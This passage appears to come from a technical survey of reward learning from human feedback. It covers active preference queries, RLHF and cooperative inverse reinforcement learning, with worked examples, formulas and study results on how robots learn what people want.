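They first tested the system on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 700 human comparisons per task, it did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, however, it beat a comparable algorithm that had the true reward. The game only rewards passing other cars, which an untrained system rarely does by chance, but the human judges also favoured clips that showed progress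 towards passing a car.

In the most striking result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright from 900 comparisons between pairs of clips, which took less than an hour. None of the researchers could have demonstrated a backflip in the robot's body. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* counts the comparisons as 900 bits of feedback, because a choice between two clips carries at most one bit. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the result shows what a well-informed judge can teach, and an ordinary user might need more comparisons.

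The timing of the questions mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, so they contained little evidence about the situations a better player would reach. A system that keeps asking questions can ask about those situations as they arise.

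Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a familiar way to train chatbots, applies the same method to text. People compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Halving the range

The system still has to choose which comparisons to ask for. Suppose the robot is learning how much Alice minds it crossing her rug. Let w be the longest detour she would want it to make to avoid the rug, as a fraction of ten metres, and suppose the robot treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It can ask whether she would rather it crossed the rug or went five metres out of its way. If she always answers correctly, her answer shows whether w is above or below 0.5.

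The robot can then halve the remaining range with each further question. After n answers the range is 1/2ⁿ wide, so ten answers leave a width of 1/1024, or about a centimetre of detour. Ten questions about randomly chosen detours would leave an average width of one sixth, or about 1.7 metres.

Watching could be worse than either. If Alice always went round her rug, the robot would learn only that she minds crossing it at least as much as making two extra moves. The maximum-entropy method could give a more precise figure only because she sometimes acted against her preferences, and because it assumed a particular pattern in these lapses.

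Sadigh and colleagues extended this halving to several unknown weights and unreliable answers. Their criterion is *volume removal*. When Alice picks an option c, Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's belief in each θ by P(c | θ), so before rescaling it removes a share 1 − P(c | θ) of that belief. The robot looks for the pair of options that removes most, even if she gives the answer that removes less. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write this as

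$$\max_{c_1,\,c_2}\ \min\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1 - P(c_1 \mid \theta)\big],\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[1 - P(c_2 \mid \theta)\big]\Big\}$$

The question about a five-metre detour scores ½, the highest possible score. In Sadigh and colleagues' driving simulation, a system that designed comparisons this way found the right reward faster than systems that did not actively choose their questions.

The person has to wait, though, while the system designs each comparison. Bıyık and Sadigh generated ten comparisons at once, which reduces the waiting, but the tenth can't take account of the first nine answers. They also had to stop the system from asking ten versions of the same question. One of their methods starts with a large pool of promising comparisons, finds the two most alike, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.

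### Questions too close to call

A serious flaw in volume removal is that it can choose questions people can't answer reliably. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) explains this with another household robot, which has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move when it reaches for a plate. The robot starts by assigning every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second the same probability of being her favourite. To divide that range in half, it asks whether she would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. Her answer would show which half her favourite was in if she could judge speed perfectly, but a real person can't see the difference between those speeds.

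For example, suppose Alice loses one unit of reward for each metre per second between the robot's speed and her favourite, and answers according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. If her favourite is 2, she picks 4.9 over 5.1 with probability 0.55. The robot learns almost nothing from this answer, because she would be nearly as likely to give it if her favourite were 8. A choice between 3 and 7 divides the range at the same point, but she picks the speed closer to her favourite with probability 0.98.

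| Options, in metres per second | Volume removed | Information gain, in bits | Expected gain in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 or 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.9 or 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.12 |

Volume removal gives all three questions the same score. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between identical options always gets the highest possible score. They conclude that the method works in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question is imperfect and tends to stop at another question that happens to be more useful.

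They propose choosing questions by *information gain* instead:

$$I(\theta; c \mid C) = H(c \mid C) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(c \mid \theta, C)\big]$$

C is the set of options and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin flip. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what Alice will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her preferences, which measures how hard she finds the question. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but Alice finds obvious. In all three rows, the robot has no idea which option she will choose, so the first term is one bit. The second term is almost one bit for the choice between 4.9 and 5.1, but only 0.30 for the choice between 3 and 7.

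The last column of the table uses a third criterion, the *expected value of information*, which measures how much better the robot expects to do once it has the answer:

$$\text{EVOI}(C) = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid c}\big[r_\theta(a)\big]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[r_\theta(a)\big]$$

where a is whatever the robot might do next. With no answers, its best choice is to move at 5 metres per second, and it expects to be 2.5 away from her favourite. Once she has chosen between 3 and 7, it moves at about 2.5 or 7.5 and expects to be only 1.4 away.

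Information gain and the value of information can favour different questions. If a robot's arm can't move faster than 4 metres per second, learning whether a person would prefer 7 or 9 would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the reward parameters θ but wouldn't help it decide what to do. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites evidence that choosing questions by uncertainty about these parameters can be suboptimal for this sort of reason. The alternative is to choose by regret. Wilde, Kulić and Smith's version finds the best trajectory under each of two possible reward functions, and asks the person to compare a pair for which acting on the wrong reward function would give a much worse result. *APReL* (2021), a software library for active reward learning, includes this method as an option. It requires a quick way to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which complex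 tasks rarely allow. Christiano and colleagues would ideally have used the value of information too, but they settled for training several reward models and asking about the clips for which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than asking at random.

### Easy questions in practice

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into baskets. They simulated 100 people with random preferences for each task. Information gain learned these preferences faster in all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Volume removal improved when the simulated people could answer "about equal", but it was still slower than information gain.

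They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a task with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations they also saw the final behaviour each method had learned, and preferred the one from information gain. These samples are small, but the agreement between simulated and real people is reassuring because only the simulated people were guaranteed to follow the Boltzmann rule.

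The best possible series of questions is too hard to compute, so the robot picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that the robot loses relatively little by doing this. If it chooses from a finite list and sampling errors are negligible, it can learn at least 95 per cent as much as it would from the best possible series by asking about three times as many questions.

A robot should also stop asking questions when the answers are no longer worth the person's effort. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, based for example on the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the question's information gain. The robot should stop as soon as the result is negative for every remaining question. It doesn't need to look further ahead, because what it learns from one question overlaps with what it could learn from others, so no question is expected to become more informative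 later. In their simulations, this rule stopped the questions close to the best time.

The rule depends on how the robot converts information into cost. If Alice answered the rug questions perfectly, each halving would give the robot exactly one bit, so it would never stop asking if a question cost less than one bit. But the first answer would reduce its expected error by 1.25 metres and the tenth by only about 2.4 millimetres. A rule based on the value of information would have stopped the robot long before the tenth question. The problem is less severe when Alice's answers are unreliable, because she can't tell such similar detours apart, so the information from each answer also shrinks.

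### When the person doesn't know the answer

Choosing options that are easy to tell apart prevents one kind of wrong answer, but Irving and Askell still expect people to get many questions wrong. Quick answers mostly reflect intuition and its biases. Some questions require knowledge the person doesn't have. For example, judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice may require knowing both medicine and law. Other questions, such as how to design the best transport system for a city, would take anyone too long to answer. And sometimes the right answer depends on a community's customs. Researchers would then have to ask its members what someone should do, because asking what most people do could be misleading.

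Irving and Askell still think that there is a right answer in such cases, roughly the one the person would give if she had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and some help in avoiding her biases. To get closer to it, they suggest that a system could ask Alice whether she prefers A or B in light of a particular argument, rather than simply which she prefers. Their main proposal, *debate*, has two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. If one recommends that Alice take a holiday in Bali, the other can point out that her passport won't arrive in time, and the first can reply that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Alice can weigh both points, even though she might not have thought of either herself.

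"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" acknowledges that having AI systems debate in front of a human judge could make the judge's answers worse. A judge who readily accepts arguments that flatter her biases would end up with more biased answers than if she had heard no debate. The paper therefore calls for social scientists to run the experiments first with people in place of the AI systems, so that research on human judgement doesn't have to wait for better AI.

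They suggest that, in the meantime, an AI system that notices people disagree, or that a question is too hard for them, can usually delay and gather more information. This is an advantage of asking over watching, because a robot that only watches can't check with people before it acts.

### Questions in ordinary language

A comparison between two options gives at most one bit of information, and a person could often say much more in a sentence. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) describes a robot that asks people about individual features as well as trajectories. In simulation, it learned the true reward much faster than with comparisons alone, especially when people fully understood their own preferences.

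Language models made it possible to ask people almost anything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, observe that people describe their own wishes badly. Somebody who says she likes articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve her serve, and she probably won't think to mention whether she enjoys satire about tennis. In their approach, *generative active task elicitation*, a language model asks her questions and uses her replies to predict what she would decide in new cases.

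The study tested three ways for the model to ask questions. The model could invent an example and ask about it, such as whether the user would read an article on fusion cuisine. It could ask yes-or-no questions about broader tastes, such as whether she likes reading about health. Or it could ask open questions, such as what her hobbies are and why she enjoys them. Open questions can elicit the most general information, but they take more effort to answer and may be too vague.

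The experiment had 388 participants and used GPT-4 both to ask the questions and to make the predictions. Each participant spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what counts as a valid email address. They then judged new cases, and the researchers measured the probability GPT-4 had assigned to each participant's answer. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences, and others labelled existing articles.

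The model's questions often led to better predictions than the paragraphs or labels did. Participants reported that answering took no more mental effort, and the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. The last result is a strong argument for asking, because people can't volunteer preferences about cases that haven't occurred to them. But the benefit seems to have come from the kind of question rather than careful selection of examples. In preliminary tests in which language models played both roles, Li and colleagues found no significant difference between picking existing examples for informativeness, for variety or at random.

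Later work in robotics uses language. In *Active reward learning and iterative trajectory improvement from comparative language feedback* (2025), people watch a robot's behaviour and say how it should differ, rather than choosing between two trajectories. The robot learned better and faster from these remarks than from comparisons, in simulation and with real people, and most users preferred giving them. MAPLE, a 2025 framework by Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, keeps the comparisons but uses a language model to help choose them and make them easier to answer.

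### Asking about what a lesson left out

To ask useful questions, a robot needs an accurate estimate of what it doesn't know. Many systems start from a few demonstrations and then ask questions to refine what they have learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, point out that these demonstrations can mislead the robot because people can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer it carefully around her laptop but forget how close it gets to her. The robot will then be quite confident that she doesn't mind it coming close, and will waste its first questions correcting that mistake.

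Their solution first sorts the task's features into three groups: those the person demonstrated well, those she neglected, and those irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. An earlier method of theirs detects the neglected features from the variation in the demonstrations, and a language model identifies the irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features. For neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible, and for irrelevant ones it assumes a weight near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain, as Bıyık and colleagues do. Since nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, it asks about those without further instruction.

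The robot also tells her what it is unsure about and asks her to concentrate on that. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving every feature its own reliability:

$$P(\xi^A \mid w, \beta) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi^A)\big)}{\exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi^A)\big) + \exp\big(\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(\xi^B)\big)}$$

Here φ_l measures feature l in each of the trajectories ξᴬ and ξᴮ, w_l is the feature's weight in her reward, and β_l is how much she attends to it. If the robot asks her to consider only its distance from her, it sets β_l to zero for every other feature and draws no conclusions about the laptop from her answer.

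In simulation, a robot arm carried either a coffee cup past a laptop and a person, or a utensil past a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and features that the simulated teacher had neglected, robots that had corrected their starting beliefs earned 13.0 per cent more reward than standard robots after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the person's position and where the utensil was pointing.

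Explanations helped less consistently. With only one neglected feature, they sped up learning at first, but the results got worse after a few more questions. The robot can't learn from answers about a single feature how to balance it against the others. As it became more certain that it should keep away from the person, it gave too little weight to everything else.

Twelve people took part in a study of the coffee task, answering ten comparisons in each of two versions. Corrected beliefs and explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. Participants found the questions easier with explanations and understood their purpose better, but did not feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn. They also did not significantly prefer the explanations overall. Some liked being told what to look at, while others wanted to balance the features for themselves.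 The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study did not test whether it could identify them itself. In simulation, misidentifying them made the robot discard things it had learned correctly.

The participants watched simulated trajectories on a screen because it would be unsafe for a real arm to carry out every trajectory they might be asked to compare. The same is true for any robot that learns from comparisons. A safety filter would solve that problem but leave only acceptable behaviour to compare, and Merker and colleagues cite evidence that a robot trained only on such comparisons overrates behaviour people would reject.

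### What Alice learns from the questions

People also draw conclusions about what a robot has learned from the questions it asks, and those conclusions can be wrong. In Habibian and colleagues' example, a robot learning to put away the dishes already knows where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative comparison may be between a trajectory that stays low and stacks the plates properly, and one that stays high and leaves them in the wrong place. The answer helps the robot learn about height. But the person answering has already answered several questions about where the plates go, and the robot still seems not to know.

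Habibian and colleagues model her as drawing conclusions from the options. If the trajectories in a question differ in some feature, she thinks the robot is unsure about it. If they agree, she thinks it has made up its mind. Let z stand for what the robot has learned and how sure it is. She then considers a question C likely to come from a robot in state z to the extent that the two match:

$$P(C \mid z) \propto \exp\big(-\lVert(\mu_C, \sigma_C) - z\rVert^2\big)$$

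where μ_C and σ_C are the average and the spread of each feature across the options. The robot can use this model to choose questions that are informative and also give her an accurate picture. It adds the two aims together:

$$\max_C\ I(\theta; c \mid C) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

z* is the robot's actual state of learning, b_H(z*) is how strongly she believes in it after seeing the question, and λ sets how much this matters. In the dishes example, the robot would show her two trajectories that both stack the plates properly but carry them at different heights. Early on it mostly gathers information. As it has less left to learn, its questions increasingly serve to show her what it knows.

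In simulation, purely informative questions gave people no better an idea of what the robot had learned than random questions did. The robot learned just as quickly from the combined questions, and people had a much more accurate idea of what it had learned. Those simulated people followed Habibian and colleagues' own model, so the studies with real people are better evidence. In one, ten participants answered twelve questions from a robot that the researchers had prevented from learning which cup to pick up. Participants couldn't tell what it had and hadn't learned when it asked purely informative questions, but they correctly identified the cup as the problem when it asked the combined ones.

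The same ten people taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop whenever they thought it was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With the combined questions, participants stopped after about six. With purely informative questions, which were meant to save them effort, they never felt confident enough to stop and answered all twelve, twice as many.

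## The case for treating it as a cooperative game

A robot that chooses its questions partly for what Alice will learn from them is already treating her as someone who watches it and adapts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their formulation of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what people really want, on this idea. Their formulation, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), is a two-player game with a shared reward that only the person knows.

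The main attraction is that nobody has to program the robot to ask questions or tell Alice to teach. Each will do so whenever it raises the shared reward. In the earlier tea-or-coffee example, one answer cut the robot's expected loss on its next drink from 1.00 to 0.24. If the time and annoyance of a question reduce the reward by 0.1, the robot should ask. Once it has seen her choose tea twice, it expects to lose only 0.04, so it should not ask. Likewise, if the robot is going to make Alice's drinks for years, a few minutes spent teaching it now will be worthwhile. In a related game about an off switch, the robot's uncertainty about what Alice wants gives it a reason to let her turn it off.

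Earlier models had some of these features. Research on optimal teaching looks for the examples from which a learner will learn fastest, whereas in CIRL efficient learning is a by-product of wanting a good result. Fern and colleagues' model of helping someone with a hidden goal treats the person as part of the robot's environment, so she has no reason to teach the robot. Economists study how employers design incentives for workers who have desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot has no such desires, so any misalignment comes from what the person knows and the robot doesn't. That assumes designers can reliably give a machine whatever objective they choose, which is itself a hard problem.

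Language shows most clearly what inverse reinforcement learning leaves out. Hadfield-Menell told the podcaster Daniel Filan that under the method's assumptions, people can't describe their goals to a system in words and can only show it how they would like it to talk. A description makes sense as evidence of someone's goals only if the speaker is thinking about what the listener will do with it.

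### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

| Part | What it is | In Alice's kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S | The possible states of the world | Which ingredients are ready |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the person and to the robot | Prepare an ingredient, or wait |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | The probability of each next state, given the present one and both actions | Slicing bread leaves sliced bread |
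| Θ | The possible reward parameters | The meals Alice might want |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 for the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | The probability of each starting state and reward parameter | An empty worktop, every meal equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | A late meal is worth less |

The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀ and see the state, but only Alice sees θ, which stays fixed. At each step, both players act, see each other's actions and receive the reward, and the world moves to its next state. The robot can base its actions on all the states and actions so far, but it doesn't observe the rewards, which would reveal θ.

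Solving the game means finding the pair of policies, one for Alice and one for the robot, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is a special case in which Alice's policy is fixed in advance (she acts as an expert who ignores the robot) and the robot plays the best response to it.

### One planner for two players

Planning is usually much harder when two agents share a reward but see different things. Each has to consider what the other may have seen, what the other believes about what it has seen, and so on without end. Researchers call such a problem a *decentralised* POMDP. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the effort of solving a Markov decision process is polynomial in its size. For a POMDP it is essentially exponential, and for a decentralised one essentially doubly exponential,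 meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Two agents with only two actions and two possible observations each have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies for a task of five steps. These growth rates are worst cases for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that the complexity classification changes when there is no fixed end.

A CIRL game avoids the worst of this because Alice has only one secret, θ, which never changes. Both players see everything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both of them see. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives Alice a rule to apply to her own θ, such as "prepare tomatoes if you want soup, and bread if you want a sandwich".

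The coordinator is a single agent that doesn't know θ, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a reward parameter, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A kitchen with 1,000 world states and four possible meals has 4,000 hidden states. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include everything each agent had observed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward. Even without a real coordinator, the two players can also carry out any plan it could make, because both have seen everything it would have seen and each can work out what it would have told them to do.

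This also means there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ, and can forget how it reached that belief. An agent in a POMDP can always act optimally on its belief alone, and the robot has the same belief as the coordinator because they have the same evidence. Alice's choice depends on the state, θ and the robot's belief, because how much she should teach depends on what the robot already knows.

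### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that the best demonstration can differ from the best performance. A paperclip is worth θ to Alice and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. Alice goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, and then, working alone, it can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

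The robot's turn is easier to analyse. It will get no more evidence, so it should act on the average value of θ in its belief, as Ramachandran and Amir's result about average rewards implies. If Alice acts as an expert, she makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips whenever it is above. If the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if it sees two paperclips. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of one kind are worth 45, so the robot makes 50 of each.

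Alice can predict all this, so she is really choosing between three totals.

| Alice makes | The robot makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

The third column has 51 in the middle row because 51 paperclips and 51 staples are worth 51θ + 51(1 − θ), whatever θ is. She should switch from staples to one of each at the point where the first two totals are equal, and from one of each to paperclips where the last two are:

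$$92(1-\theta) = 51 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446 \qquad\qquad 92\,\theta = 51 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta = \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554$$

Between these two values she should make one of each, although an expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so she gives up 0.02. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so her net gain is 4.08.

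The robot has no reason to change its behaviour when she does this. If she chooses one of each, it now infers that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still 0.5, so 50 of each is still its best reply. Each player is making the best response to the other.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that in some games, though not necessarily all, an expert demonstration is not the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects one. In this game, Alice departs from the expert's choice for only about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ. Averaged over all possible values, the total reward rises from 69.00 to 69.27. The gain is small, but a robot that knew θ from the start could have raised the total only to 69.28, so her teaching recovers almost all the reward that would have been lost because the robot didn't know θ.

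### Teaching a robot that expects an expert

With three possible demonstrations, Alice can compare them all. In a larger task she can't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a good demonstration in a cheaper way. A robot that uses inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward will try to match the features of what it has seen. Alice should therefore show it a trajectory τ with roughly the features that she would like its own behaviour to have:

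$$\tau = \arg\max_\tau\; \theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here φ(τ) counts the features along her demonstration, φ_θ is the average feature count under a policy that acts on the true θ, and η sets how much reward she will give up to make her preferences clear.

They tested this rule on a grid. The reward in each square depended on its distance from several known points, and θ set how good or bad it was to be near each of them. A simulated person steered the robot from the middle of the map, and the robot used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward. The robot then had to act alone from a random square. In one example, the map had two good areas. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides that area's location. The instructive demonstration visited both areas.

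The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 random settings of θ, with either three or ten features. Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives the averages, where lower is better.

| | Regret, 3 features | Regret, 10 features | Error in inferred reward, 3 features | Error in inferred reward, 10 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert demonstration | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Instructive demonstration | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

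With three features, teaching removed nearly all the regret. With ten, it removed almost three-quarters of the regret, even though it hardly improved the robot's estimate of the reward. The robot had apparently learned the parts of the reward that affected its behaviour but was still wrong about much of the rest.

The simulated person knew θ exactly and which algorithm the robot was running, so these figures show how much an ideal teacher could achieve. Real users may achieve much less.

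A follow-up experiment varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher to be, and regret was lowest at an intermediate value. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, as with β = 0 in Alice's kitchen. A robot that assumes perfect behaviour is also hard to teach, because many different rewards have the same best trajectory. If the robot expects to see only best trajectories, Alice can't show it which of those rewards is hers. If it allows for some imperfection, she can depart slightly from the best route to tell it more about her reward.

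### Cooking together

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but many actions, because each instruction to Alice must cover every reward she might have. Suppose she and the robot can each prepare one of three ingredients or wait. With two possible recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for Alice and four actions for the robot, or 64 combinations. With six recipes, there are 16,384. In general there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| combinations, so exact methods soon become impractical.

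Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through Alice's rules. Planning methods for POMDPs work backwards from the end of the task and record how much each plan for the robot is worth in each hidden state. Alice knows the hidden state. Once the method has fixed what the robot will do after each of her actions, it can simply look up which action is best for her:

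$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\; \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

In this formula, s includes θ, σ is a plan, and α_σ(s) is the plan's value. Under σ, the robot takes action aᴿ now and then follows the plan v(aᴴ) if Alice does aᴴ. The search now covers only the robot's actions, and Malik and colleagues proved that it still finds the best policy.

They tried both methods on a cooking game with two ingredients.

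| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new method took five seconds. Replacing the maximum in its formula with a Boltzmann-rational choice also lets the robot plan for a partner who makes mistakes.

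The faster method made it possible to compare the cooperative solution with inverse reinforcement learning in nontrivial games. In one, Alice wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). She can't tell the robot which she wants, and each of them prepares one portion per round. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need.

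If Alice acts as an expert who ignores the robot, she picks at random among the useful ingredients. She may pick bread, which is useful for both recipes, and the robot still won't know what she is making. In the cooperative solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be a waste if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, since she would have started on the tomatoes. A sandwich needs only three portions, so they can still finish it in the second round. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the cooperative pair always made the right meal, while the pair using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

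Malik and colleagues then tested what happens when a person doesn't behave as the robot expects. Using three ingredients and four recipes, they varied both how a simulated person behaved and how the robot expected her to behave.

| The person's behaviour | Right meal, averaged over four kinds of robot |
| --- | --- |
| Teaches, without mistakes | 94% |
| Teaches, with mistakes | 91% |
| Acts as an expert, without mistakes | 70% |
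| Acts as an expert, with mistakes | 41% |

The robot's expectations about the person mattered much less. Robots that expected a teacher made the right meal 77 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76 per cent for robots that expected a flawless expert. When the person taught without mistakes, even the robot that expected a flawless expert always succeeded. In this task, most of the benefit came from the person's willingness to teach, and a robot built for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could gain from it too.

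Malik and colleagues tested whether real people will teach in what they call a very preliminary study, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. They told participants that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that expected them just to do the task. Over all the games, the student robot did only marginally better (p = 0.08), and it was clearly better only in the hardest game, which had five recipes. Still, ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is encouraging for the cooperative view, but ten of the participants had a technical background and the games lasted only two rounds.

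### When both sides read between the lines

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) bases the person's side of the game on research about how people teach each other. A *pedagogic* person chooses her actions with the robot's conclusions in mind. A *pragmatic* robot interprets her actions on that assumption, much as a listener works out what a speaker means from what the speaker chose to mention. The person in this game wants a good meal and teaches only as far as that helps her get one, whereas in Ho and colleagues' model of showing, the person's aim is to be understood.

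Fisac and colleagues write her choice and the robot's conclusion as

$$\pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\big)$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

where b is the robot's belief before she acts, b′ is its belief afterwards, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect after these two actions. The first line is the Boltzmann rule and the second is Bayes' rule, but together they go round in a circle. How the robot interprets an action depends on why Alice would take it, which depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues look for a policy and an interpretation that fit each other, starting from the last step and working backwards.

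In one example, a person wants soup but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad. Both meals need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn she does nothing. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes she is acting as if it already knew what she wanted, so her waiting doesn't correct its mistake. The pragmatic robot reasons that she would have chopped some spinach if she had wanted salad, and helps her make soup. Her actions are the same in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret them differently.

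They also computed how often each approach would succeed with four possible recipes.

| Reliability of the person | Inverse reinforcement learning | Cooperative solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The advantage is large only if the person is fairly reliable. At β = 1, even the cooperative pair usually makes the wrong meal. The simulated person also follows the same model the robot uses to interpret her.

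Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot that expects an expert can also be impossible to correct in the short term. Suppose Alice and the robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and have already stacked two. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. Alice wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone building A would certainly do that and someone building B would do it half the time, so the odds in favour of A double. They can't do more than double, even if the robot assumes she is perfectly rational. In general, if k actions are optimal for the true goal and m for the other, and the action she takes is optimal for both, the robot's belief in the true goal can rise no higher than

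$$\frac{m\,b(\theta^*)}{m\,b(\theta^*) + k\,b(\theta')}$$

where b(θ*) and b(θ′) are its earlier beliefs in the true goal and the other one. In the block example k is 1 and m is 2. If the robot gave A a probability of 0.25 before she moved, it now gives it 0.40, and it goes on to build B. Nothing Alice could have done with that block would have prevented this.

A pragmatic robot can exceed this limit. It reasons that a person who wanted B would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side means A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that for one class of games, in which each goal can have its own distinguishing action, a robot can find an optimal strategy without searching through possible beliefs. The robot works out how a naive robot would respond to an expert, how a person would respond to that naive robot, and how it should respond to that person. After the person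 acts once, the robot knows what she wants, whatever it believed before.

### Agreeing on what an action means

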